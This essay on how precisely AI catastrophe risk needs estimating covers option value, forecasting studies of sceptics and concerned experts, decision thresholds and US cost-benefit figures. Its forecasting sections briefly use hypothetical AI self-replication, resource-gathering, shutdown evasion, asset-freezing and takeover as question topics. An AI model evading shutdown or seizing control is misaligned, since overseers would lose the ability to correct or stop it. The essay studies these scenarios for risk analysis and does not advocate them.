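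The same reasoning can favour early action, because waiting may have irreversible effects too. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for cost-benefit analysts, gives climate policy as an example. Delay avoids irrecoverable spending, but warming continues in the meantime. With AI, a developer who delays a release can still release later, while a government that delays a rule may find that systems have already spread too widely for the rule to work. Option value could therefore favour both a slower release and a faster rule. Option value may also be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD guide, it justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world.

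*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) applies these ideas to regulating technologies such as AI. In its model, people learn about a technology by scaling it up, which is irreversible, and by waiting, which delays its benefits. One firm controls the pace. It may care less about the harms or gain more from success than society does, and it may know things the regulator does not.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst case for the regulator than a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, adjusted as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap by working out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. A firm that scales up more slowly than the cap allows does so to keep open the option of stopping, and this never leaves society worse off. Of the policies that do equally well in the worst case, the cap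 is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

The proof supports a flexible speed limit over a fixed ban or a tax, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be. The right limit depends on how likely the technology is to be dangerous and how quickly evidence will arrive. Both are uncertain, and any other calculation would need them too. The model also assumes one firm under one regulator, so it leaves out races between companies or countries.

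*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) considers whether a company should deploy AI fully, run a small trial, or wait. A trial costs something but teaches the company things about its own operations that it would not learn by waiting. The paper repeats a warning from earlier work that a sequence of decisions contains a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to choose later and the possible losses are limited. A limited release of a dangerous AI system might not meet these conditions if a copy could escape or the harm could not be contained.

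### Pricing research on global catastrophes

The invented examples give a catastrophe a value in units, but putting a dollar value on a real one is much harder. Barrett's *Value of GCR Information* (2017) notes that published figures for the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, therefore devised a version of the calculation that doesn't need such a figure.

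It ranks measures by cost-effectiveness, the reduction in the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar. Research is worth whatever sum could be added to the cost of the best measure chosen after the research before its cost-effectiveness fell to that of the best measure chosen without it. In simplified form:

value of research = (cost before × risk reduction after ÷ risk reduction before) − cost after

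"Before" refers to the measure chosen without the research, and "after" to the measure chosen with it. Suppose the best measure without the research costs $10 billion and lowers the annual risk by one in a million. The research would reveal another measure that costs the same but lowers the risk by 1.5 in a million. The research is worth $5 billion, because paying that much for it would bring the total to $15 billion for a reduction of 1.5 in a million, the same rate as $10 billion for one in a million.

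Barrett illustrates the method with two measures against asteroids, dark comets that telescopes struggle to see, and nuclear war. Tracking and deflecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion, and storing a year's food for everyone on Earth would cost $1.8 trillion. The food would help after any of the three disasters, but deflection works only on visible objects.

| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
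|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction per dollar, deflection | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Risk reduction per dollar, food | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Chance that food is really the better buy | 80% | 0.1% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

Including nuclear war reverses the ranking and multiplies the value of research by five. By these figures, an analyst who studied only asteroids and comets would have recommended the wrong measure and undervalued further research.

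The $400 million depends on Barrett's assumption that budgets are unlimited. If nuclear war is left out, perfect information would show that food was the better buy in only about one case in a thousand, so each such case would have to be worth something like $400 billion for the average to reach $400 million. Sums that large are possible because the food costs $1.8 trillion and the assumed budget can cover it. A space agency with $10 billion could not switch to the food stores whatever it learned, so the information would be worth nothing to it.

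Barrett also says that the formula can give a positive value to research that leaves the best measure unchanged, if the research is cheap and reduces uncertainty enough. The ordinary value of information is zero in such cases. The difference may arise partly because the derivation treats an average of ratios as a ratio of averages, and the two are generally different. The standard formula for the value of information is safer for a funder willing to put even a rough price on catastrophe.

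Barrett presents the figures as illustrations and acknowledges the simplifications. The model treats the different risks as independent and constant over time, and classifies each event as either a global catastrophe or not. In reality, many organisations share the work, each with its own budget and aims. The example leaves out AI. Adding it would require a probability distribution for the risk and another for how well each measure works, and the second may be harder to supply. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* takes the more conventional approach and estimates the expected value of learning a detection programme's results. Newberry had to do the calculation twice, once assuming that asteroids pose a real risk of human extinction and once assuming that they do not.

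## Questions that move beliefs about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, has looked for the questions about AI whose answers would most change people's estimates of the risk. Its "value of information" metric measures how much an answer would change beliefs and does not account for actions, costs or benefits.

### How the belief-change measure works

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain the measure with an invented forecaster called Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The 15.7% follows from the other figures, because her two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average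 20%.

To score the question, the institute starts with how far each answer would move her. Subtracting one probability from the other would make a move from 0.1% to 0.2% look trivial beside one from 15% to 18%, although the first doubles the risk. The institute therefore uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a new probability q with an old one p:

D = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

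D is zero if the probability stays the same, and it grows as q moves away from p. A common way to grade a forecast is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If q is the right probability, D is how much Alice's log score improves on average when she switches from p to q.

With logarithms to base 10, the rest of the calculation for Alice is:

- Moving from 20% to 28% gives D = 0.00797, and moving from 20% to 15.7% gives D = 0.00267.
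- Weighting these by the chance of each answer gives 35% × 0.00797 + 65% × 0.00267 = 0.0045.
- A crystal ball that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would take her to 100% or 0%, for an average D of 0.217. No question can do better than that.
- The question therefore scores 0.0045 / 0.217, or about 2.1% of the maximum.

The last step allows comparisons between people who start from very different estimates. Someone who starts at 0.1% is already nearly certain, so even the crystal ball gives an average D of only 0.0034.

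### What the two studies found

In the first study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then described plausible earlier events that would change their estimate. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the highest-scoring questions. They turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk.

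The top question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.34% of the maximum on average. The next, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would seriously restrict many people's lives by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions, the best of which scored only 0.28%. On average, their questions were nine times as informative as the popular ones for events by 2030 and eleven times as informative for 2050 to 2070, though the 2050 to 2070 result was not statistically significant.

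The comparison shows that people who look for informative questions can find them. This is less surprising than the ratio suggests, because users of forecasting platforms often pick questions for the importance of the event rather than for how informative the question is. There were also few raters, and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less.

The second study looked at why informed people disagree so much. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The organisers picked concerned participants they expected to put it above 10%, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and on video calls, and suggested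 questions about events by 2030 that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. A catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI, not to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

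The table shows some of the questions. Each entry is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Score | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% / 32% | 2.43% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% |
| Two major powers formally at war for a year or more | 40% / 19% | 2.04% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0.00% |
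| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1.35% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least a 5% chance | 28% / 17% | 0.43% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 1.15% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 21% / 21% | 0% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% |

The highest-scoring question for each group was whether people who think like its members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants saw this as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared, not as a reason in itself to update. If so, these questions are of little use for planning research, because they don't identify the evidence.

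The forecasts behind the scores are also unstable. One question was about two AI disasters in succession, the second larger than the first. After thinking about it for ten minutes, concerned participants gave a median risk estimate of 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they did not. After about an hour, the first figure fell to 17%, so the disasters had become a sign of lower risk instead of higher risk. Rosenberg and colleagues report that many of the rankings could be due to chance.

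### What would narrow the disagreement

A companion measure, which the institute calls "value of discrimination", scores how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people's estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake, who puts the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who puts it at 22.9%. Their example question is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown.

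If evaluators find this, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If they don't, Blake would hardly move, Yael would drop to 19.4%, and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. Blake thinks a positive finding is 15% likely, and Yael thinks it is 31.5% likely. As a compromise, the institute uses the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of 22%. The expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The institute itself measures disagreement with Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions instead of the gap in points, and by that measure it shrinks by 5.35%.

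This question was the best in the study for bringing the groups together. Blake and Yael were the median pair. Most of the expected narrowing comes from concerned people becoming less worried if the finding never appears. The sceptics would become much more worried if it did appear, but they think that is very unlikely.

However, Yael has no reason to expect the gap to shrink. By Yael's probabilities, the two possible estimates average 22.9%, which is where they started. The expected gap falls only because the compromise probability of a positive finding is lower than Yael's. So the 5% reflects a disagreement about what evaluators will find, which events could settle without either person persuading the other.

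Even a very good question could not have moved the sceptics much on average. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%, because their possible future estimates, weighted by likelihood, must average 0.1%. The answers to several questions together might move them more than one answer would, but the study did not cover combinations.

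### Answers that have already arrived

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but at least one appears to have been answered: whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from Hilbert's problems or the Millennium Prize problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, was produced with AI and appeared in November 2026. The median sceptic had given AI a 20% chance of solving any of these problems, and the median concerned participant 10%.

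Neither group had expected a striking advance in what AI can do to change their view of the danger much. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 20% if the advance happened and about 24% if it did not, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not. They may react differently in practice. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet some lowered them during the study because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

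The sceptics' short-term forecasts look too cautious in other respects. In the earlier tournament, in 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that then occurred.

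The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it is unclear how much this should count against the sceptics' forecasts for 2100. Both groups in the 2023 study already gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Fast progress is therefore evidence against the sceptics' timing, but it has less bearing on their other arguments, such as that it would be hard to kill everyone.

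*Introducing LEAP* describes a panel the institute has since set up to survey AI experts repeatedly. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. Like the question about superforecasters changing their minds, this was a forecast of other people's opinions. The institute first reported it as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after criticism.

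### High scores and better choices

The example of the invented funder from earlier sections shows how much a belief-change score can differ from the value of information for a decision. The risk starts at 20%. Premise A concerns the severity of the hazard, and premise B is that clear warning signs will appear in time.

| Premise | Risk after learning the answer | Average divergence | Score | Worth to the funder |
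|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% or 38% | 0.052 | 24% | 0 |
| B | 19% or 21% | 0.00014 | 0.06% | 2.9 units |

A scores almost 400 times as high as B, but only B can change the funder's choice, so the score ranks them in the wrong order for this decision. The ranking is right for a forecaster who only has to report a probability and is judged only by log score, just as ranking by variance share is right for a forecaster judged by squared error.

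A good defense of the measure is that a published set of questions may serve ministries, companies and charities whose options the forecasters do not know, and some of them need to learn about A. Suppose another funder can afford only one project, which halves the risk for 5 units. The project is worth funding if the hazard is severe but not if it is mild, so learning A is worth 2 units to this funder and learning B is worth nothing. More generally, an answer can affect a choice through the risk estimate only if it changes that estimate. McCaslin and colleagues similarly argue that an event is relevant to policy in proportion to how likely it is and how strongly it bears on an outcome that matters for present decisions.

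But an answer can also change a choice without changing the risk estimate. If the risk were exactly 20% whether or not the signs appeared, B would score zero and still be worth about 3 units to the first funder, because its answer determines whether preparing works. In McCaslin and colleagues' plan, forecasters first find informative questions, then estimate the risk, and later predict which policies would reduce it most and at what cost. But a question like B would probably have dropped out at the first stage.

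The forecasts in these studies also can't be used as estimates of how well a policy works. The concerned group's median risk was 9% if countries agreed to and enforced a pause in AI research of at least six months by 2030, and about 22% if they did not. This difference doesn't show that a pause would more than halve the risk, because a world in which rival governments have agreed on one is probably more cooperative in other ways, and may have had a serious scare. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered such differences, so they avoid claims about whether participants thought an event would itself raise or lower the risk.

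The experts in the first study thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI gave a clear warning of its dangers as it would be otherwise. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study wrote that a warning may well be a sign that AI is dangerous, but could also frighten people into action and so reduce the risk. A single conditional probability combines these two effects, and a government deciding how to respond to a warning needs to separate them.

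### Where the two groups were closer

Part of the gap between the groups comes from the definition of catastrophe. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the second study thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from an AI takeover. In the rest, AI would control the future, but many people would survive and the economy would grow. The institute replied that it had struggled to write a precise question about takeover and wanted a better one.

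Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period, the next thousand years. The harms were extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
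| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.

These similar totals are weak evidence that the groups would support the same policies. Someone who expects the harm before 2100 has reason to act now, while someone who expects most of it after 2200 might leave much of the work to later generations, who will know more. The totals also combine very different outcomes. The groups' median estimates for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than the other harms.

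Some of the sceptics' own remarks are better evidence of common ground. One wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were far too high. Those figures are close to the groups' median estimates of the chance that AI will kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, which were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned participants. Another sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A forecaster who had worked on the earlier tournament argued in a comment on the institute's summary that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would probably justify spending a small part of world output on prevention.

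Most of the sceptics' remarks come from online discussion, so it is hard to tell how many others agreed or which policies they had in mind. The first sceptic is right about any measure that is worth taking even if the risk is only 1%. A measure that imposed heavy burdens on everyone might be justified at 25% but not at 1%, so the disagreement between the groups would matter for that decision.

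## Whether a risk above about one percent is enough to act on

The sceptic who saw no difference in policy between a 1% and a 25% risk is not alone. In *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a forum author who writes as harsimony argues that once the risk is above about 1%, working out exactly where it lies changes little. The argument has three premises:

- The chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century is plausibly greater than 1%.
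- No other risk, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, seems to reach 1%, so AI is the most important one.
- The worthwhile projects, and the resources they deserve, would be much the same at 1% as at 99%, because people probably need to try as many things as possible, and quickly.

harsimony challenged readers to name a project that they would exclude at 1–10% but include at 90–99%. One commenter took harsimony's side and compared humanity to someone in a car with no brakes, heading for a cliff. The driver needs to know whether there is a minute left or ten days. The exact chance of dying in the fall matters only if it gets the driver to do something.

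Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, replied that his own work on setting priorities had taught him the opposite. He would rather have robust, widely credible estimates of the risk than billions of dollars for reducing it. He wrote that such estimates are critical for setting budgets across causes and for judging whether some actions are good or bad. For example, racing to build AGI with less concern for accidents might make sense if the danger of a rival misusing AGI were much greater than that of an accident, but would be reckless if it were much smaller. Companies face a similar comparison when they decide how long to delay a release for safety testing.

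### When a question can stay open

harsimony's conclusion would follow from a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retells Savage's story of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to the purchase. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and decides that he would. He reaches the same answer for the Republican. He should therefore buy now, without waiting to learn who wins.

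In the same way, if one option is best at every risk between 1% and 99%, a funder who is sure that the risk is in that range can choose that option without estimating the risk more precisely. Savage thought that hardly anyone would reject the principle, but he also remarked that it seldom settles a real decision.

The principle has an exception that matters for AI. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed the election to one for mayor and supposed that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. If the Democrat would be a disaster for the city, buying could be a good deal after the election, whoever had won, but a terrible deal before it. Pearl concludes that the principle holds only if the choice does not change the probability of the event.

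Someone who ignored this condition could argue against all safety work. If a catastrophe is going to happen, money spent on preventing it is wasted, and if it isn't, the money was never needed, so doing nothing looks better either way. This argument fails because safety work changes how likely the catastrophe is. A funder can safely apply the principle to the risk that would exist without further action, because that risk is the same whichever option the funder picks.

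People often fail to reason as Savage recommended. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), by the psychologists Tversky and Shafir, describes cases in which people would choose an option if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it had not, but avoided it when they did not know. FORRT's entry of the same title, in a catalogue of repeated experiments, records that a 2021 replication found the effect again in a problem about paying to know an outcome, but not in one about choosing under risk. A funder who pays for a more precise risk estimate that could not change any grant may be making a similar mistake.

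### Where the thresholds lie

To find out whether one option is best throughout a range, a funder needs the threshold probabilities, the risks at which two options are equally good. Doctors have long used them to decide when a disease is likely enough to treat. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give a version that divides the harm done by a treatment by its effectiveness times the harm done by the disease. In the terms used here:

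threshold probability = cost of the option / (effectiveness × size of the loss)

In the invented example from earlier sections, a catastrophe is a loss of 100 units. Preparing a response to warning signs is a loss of 0.1 units and removes 38% of the risk on average. Preparing is therefore better than doing nothing if the risk is above 0.1 / (0.38 × 100), or about 0.26%.

Acting now costs 0.2 units and removes half of the risk. It is better than doing nothing above a risk of 0.4%, but at that level preparing is better still. Acting now costs 0.1 units more than preparing and removes an extra 12% of the risk, so by the same formula it becomes the better choice above 0.1 / (0.12 × 100), or 0.83%.

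The funder should do nothing below 0.26%, prepare between 0.26% and 0.83%, and act now above 0.83%. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a similar medical model from 1980, in which a doctor does nothing if a disease is very unlikely, investigates further if it is more likely, and treats it if it is likely enough.

| Risk if nobody acts | Gain from acting now | Gain from preparing | Best option |
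|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | −0.14 | −0.05 | Do nothing |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.09 | Prepare |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Act now |
| 20% | 9.80 | 7.50 | Act now |
| 25% | 12.30 | 9.40 | Act now |

Harsimony is right for this funder. Acting now is the best choice at any risk of 1% or more, so the funder doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 1%, 25% or higher. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics finished with a median estimate of 0.12% and the concerned forecasters with 20%, and those estimates call for different choices.

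A wrong choice near a threshold loses little. At a risk of 0.5%, a funder who acts now instead of preparing loses only 0.04 units. Mistakes far from a threshold can cause large losses, and here underestimating the risk is far worse than overestimating it. Doing nothing because the risk seems to be 0.12% loses 9.8 units if the right figure is 20%, while acting now because the risk seems to be 20% loses 0.14 units if the right figure is 0.12%.

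Nothing in the formula makes 1% special. With the loss of 1,000 units used in the earlier calculations, spending one unit to halve the risk is worthwhile at any risk above 0.2%. Spending 12 units to halve it is worthwhile only above 2.4%. That threshold rises to 6% if the 12 units remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 12% if they remove a tenth. Someone who knew only that the risk was above 1% would know that the one-unit measure was worthwhile, but not whether any of the others were.

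### Whether AI is above 1% and its rivals below

Many good forecasters would reject the claim that the risk exceeds 1%. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* reproduces the main results of the institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%.

However, harsimony needs only the claim that such a risk is plausible, which can be enough to act on. A funder who is unsure which estimate to trust should average them, weighted by how likely each is to be right. Suppose the funder in the example thinks the risk is probably 0.12% but might be 20%. If the higher figure has more than about a 4% chance of being right, the average is above 0.83% and the funder should act now.

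A percentage risk also needs a time period. A commenter called Dagon asked whether the 1% applied to the next ten years or the next eighty. If the risk is constant, 1% over a century is about 0.1% per decade, which may be below the threshold for a measure that has to be paid for again every ten years.

The claim that no other risk reaches 1% conflicts with some well-known estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. AI ranks first on those figures, but if its risk were only just above 1%, engineered pandemics would rank first. Whether AI comes first therefore depends on whether its risk is above 3%.

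The ranking also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The superforecasters thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100. But for events that kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, they gave nuclear war a 4% chance and AI about 2%. The experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing such an event.

Even if AI is the largest risk, work on AI may not be the best use of the next dollar. Dagon pointed out that the size of a risk has to be multiplied by how much someone can change it. harsimony agreed, and knew of no work estimating how much different projects would reduce the AI risk. harsimony also accepted Dagon's suggestion that precision beyond the order of magnitude probably doesn't matter. This concedes a lot, since the range from 1% to 99% covers almost two orders of magnitude.

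### Whether the same projects are worthwhile at 1% and 99%

A project that gives up large benefits can meet harsimony's challenge. Suppose that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and that a long international pause in AI development would halve the risk but give up benefits worth 150 units. The pause is then worthwhile only if the risk is above 30%. It would prevent 50 units of expected harm at a risk of 10%, which is less than the benefits given up, and 450 units at a risk of 90%, which is three times as much as those benefits.

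A higher risk estimate can turn a good action into a bad one. Suppose a country could gain 30 units by building AGI before its rivals, but racing would make an accidental catastrophe, a loss of 1,000 units, 50% more likely. If the risk without a race is 2%, racing raises it to 3%, which adds 10 units of expected loss, so racing is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile once the risk without a race exceeds 6%, and at 20% it adds 100 units of expected loss.

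These figures are invented, and someone who thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than 1,000 units will get much lower thresholds. If the thresholds for every measure fell below 1%, harsimony's claim would then hold. So people who agree about the probability may still disagree about whether they need a more precise estimate.

harsimony replied to Shulman that it is more useful to know how far the risk can be reduced than where it starts. According to harsimony, cutting it from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, makes the future ten times as valuable in expectation. This is true only of the second cut, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, an improvement of a tenth. Both cuts do add nine percentage points, so they are worth the same amount, and harsimony's point stands for a project known to remove nine points. Often, though, people have a better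 idea of the share of the risk that a project would remove. Halving a 99% risk saves almost a hundred times as much as halving a 1% risk.

Shulman supported his reply with a passage by Holden Karnofsky about how hard it will be to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment). If there were good arguments that alignment will be very hard, funders could concentrate on spreading them and on getting developers and governments to cooperate. Funders could instead help the most careful developers move faster if there were good arguments that it won't be very hard. These strategies conflict, so a funder who tries as many things as possible may end up paying for both.

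Karnofsky's example concerns one premise behind the risk estimate, whereas Shulman asked for credible values of the estimate itself. Two people who both put the risk at 10% might support different strategies if one thinks alignment is hard and the other thinks careless developers will probably win the race. Shulman also gave no figures at which racing or delaying would become right or wrong, as Putera complained in *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*

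harsimony and Shulman disagree partly about whose decision is at stake. harsimony argues that in a perfect world, a 1% chance of extinction would make companies and governments very cautious, so nobody would need a narrower range. Shulman is concerned with actual companies and governments, and he wants estimates they would believe. Much of the value he describes would come from changing other people's minds, so an equally accurate estimate that convinced only one funder would be worth far less. harsimony had already granted that estimates can be useful for persuasion.

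At least one large funder publicly stated which changes in its estimates would matter to it. In 2022 Nick Beckstead announced prizes from the Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. Beckstead wrote that learning the fund's basic assumptions were wrong would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

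All four figures lie between 1% and 99%, which counts against harsimony's original claim. But an argument that moved the estimate from 15% to 20% would not have won any of these prizes. Beckstead explained that large changes would have much clearer consequences for the fund's work, which fits the weaker claim that only the order of magnitude matters. FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned, so no one got to see whether a new estimate would have changed how the fund spent its money.

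Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023. Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it drew 135 entries, and that the foundation awarded a separate $75,000 prize for the 2022 forecasting tournament as the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Funders evidently think such arguments are worth paying for, though Schukraft does not report that any grants changed as a result.

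### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A government can also use the values it already places on safety to decide whether a low risk justifies action. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* does this for the United States. It avoids relying on the premise that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because future generations would never exist. Many people reject that premise, and a government that accepted it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk.

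They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next century, they use Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or 17%. Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

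Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the decade:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence plans in the 2023 US budget request, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A network to monitor water and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| More staff and money for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
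| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

To be cautious, they raise the cost to $400 billion and assume that the package lowers the decade's risk by only 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation is:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
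- US agencies value a life saved by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year, as if every life were saved at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion.

The package therefore passes the test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a more usual value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

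We don't need to know the total risk precisely. On the cautious assumptions, the package removes about 5% of the risk and would break even if the risk were about 1.15% per decade instead of 1.85%. On the more generous assumptions, it would break even at about 0.09%. The weakest number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which most people would find hard to do.

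About 94% of the projected cost is for protection against biological threats, so the result for the whole package is of little use for judging the AI work. Under the same valuations, a $10 billion programme of AI work alone would break even if it lowered the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. If the AI risk is 1% over the century, the programme would have to remove about one sixty-fifth of the decade's share of that risk. A 1% risk could well be enough to justify research and governance on this scale.

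A risk below one percent could also be enough to act on. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.73% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. If a life is valued at $7 million and the discount rate is 3%, removing one hundredth of that risk would be worth $8.4 billion to the United States. Ord estimates that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020.

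An important objection to the case for the full package is that some of its parts may cost more than they are worth, even if the whole package is worth more than it costs. On the cautious figures, the package returns about $1.60 for each dollar, but a government can buy it in parts. Suppose the best half costs $200 billion and supplies four fifths of the risk reduction. That half is worth about $517 billion. The other half also costs $200 billion but is worth only $129 billion, so the government should leave it out.

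Shulman and Thornley give a reason to expect such differences when they point out that one measure can reduce the benefit of another. In their example, safer laboratory research and better detection of pathogens would each halve a 1% risk if adopted alone, cutting it by half a percentage point. Once one is in place, adding the other cuts the risk by only a quarter of a point. Their more generous assumptions make it much easier for weaker parts of the package to pass, but each part still needs its own calculation.

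The result also depends on which country is paying. A country with a fifth of America's population would get about a fifth of the benefit, or $129 billion on the cautious figures, so it would not buy the $400 billion package alone. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost of measures too expensive for any one of them, if they can agree to.

### When more precision is unnecessary

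A funder can stop refining the risk estimate if the plausible range contains no threshold at which the best option changes. In the invented example, a range from 1% to 25% meets this condition, as does a range from 0.3% to 0.8%, where preparing is always best. A range from 0.5% to 1% does not, but choosing the wrong option within it would lose at most 0.04 units, so a study would have to be very cheap to be worthwhile.

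Knowing that the risk is above about one percent is also enough only for a yes-or-no choice. A funder deciding how much to spend will usually want to spend more if the risk is 25% than if it is 1%, even if spending something is right in both cases.

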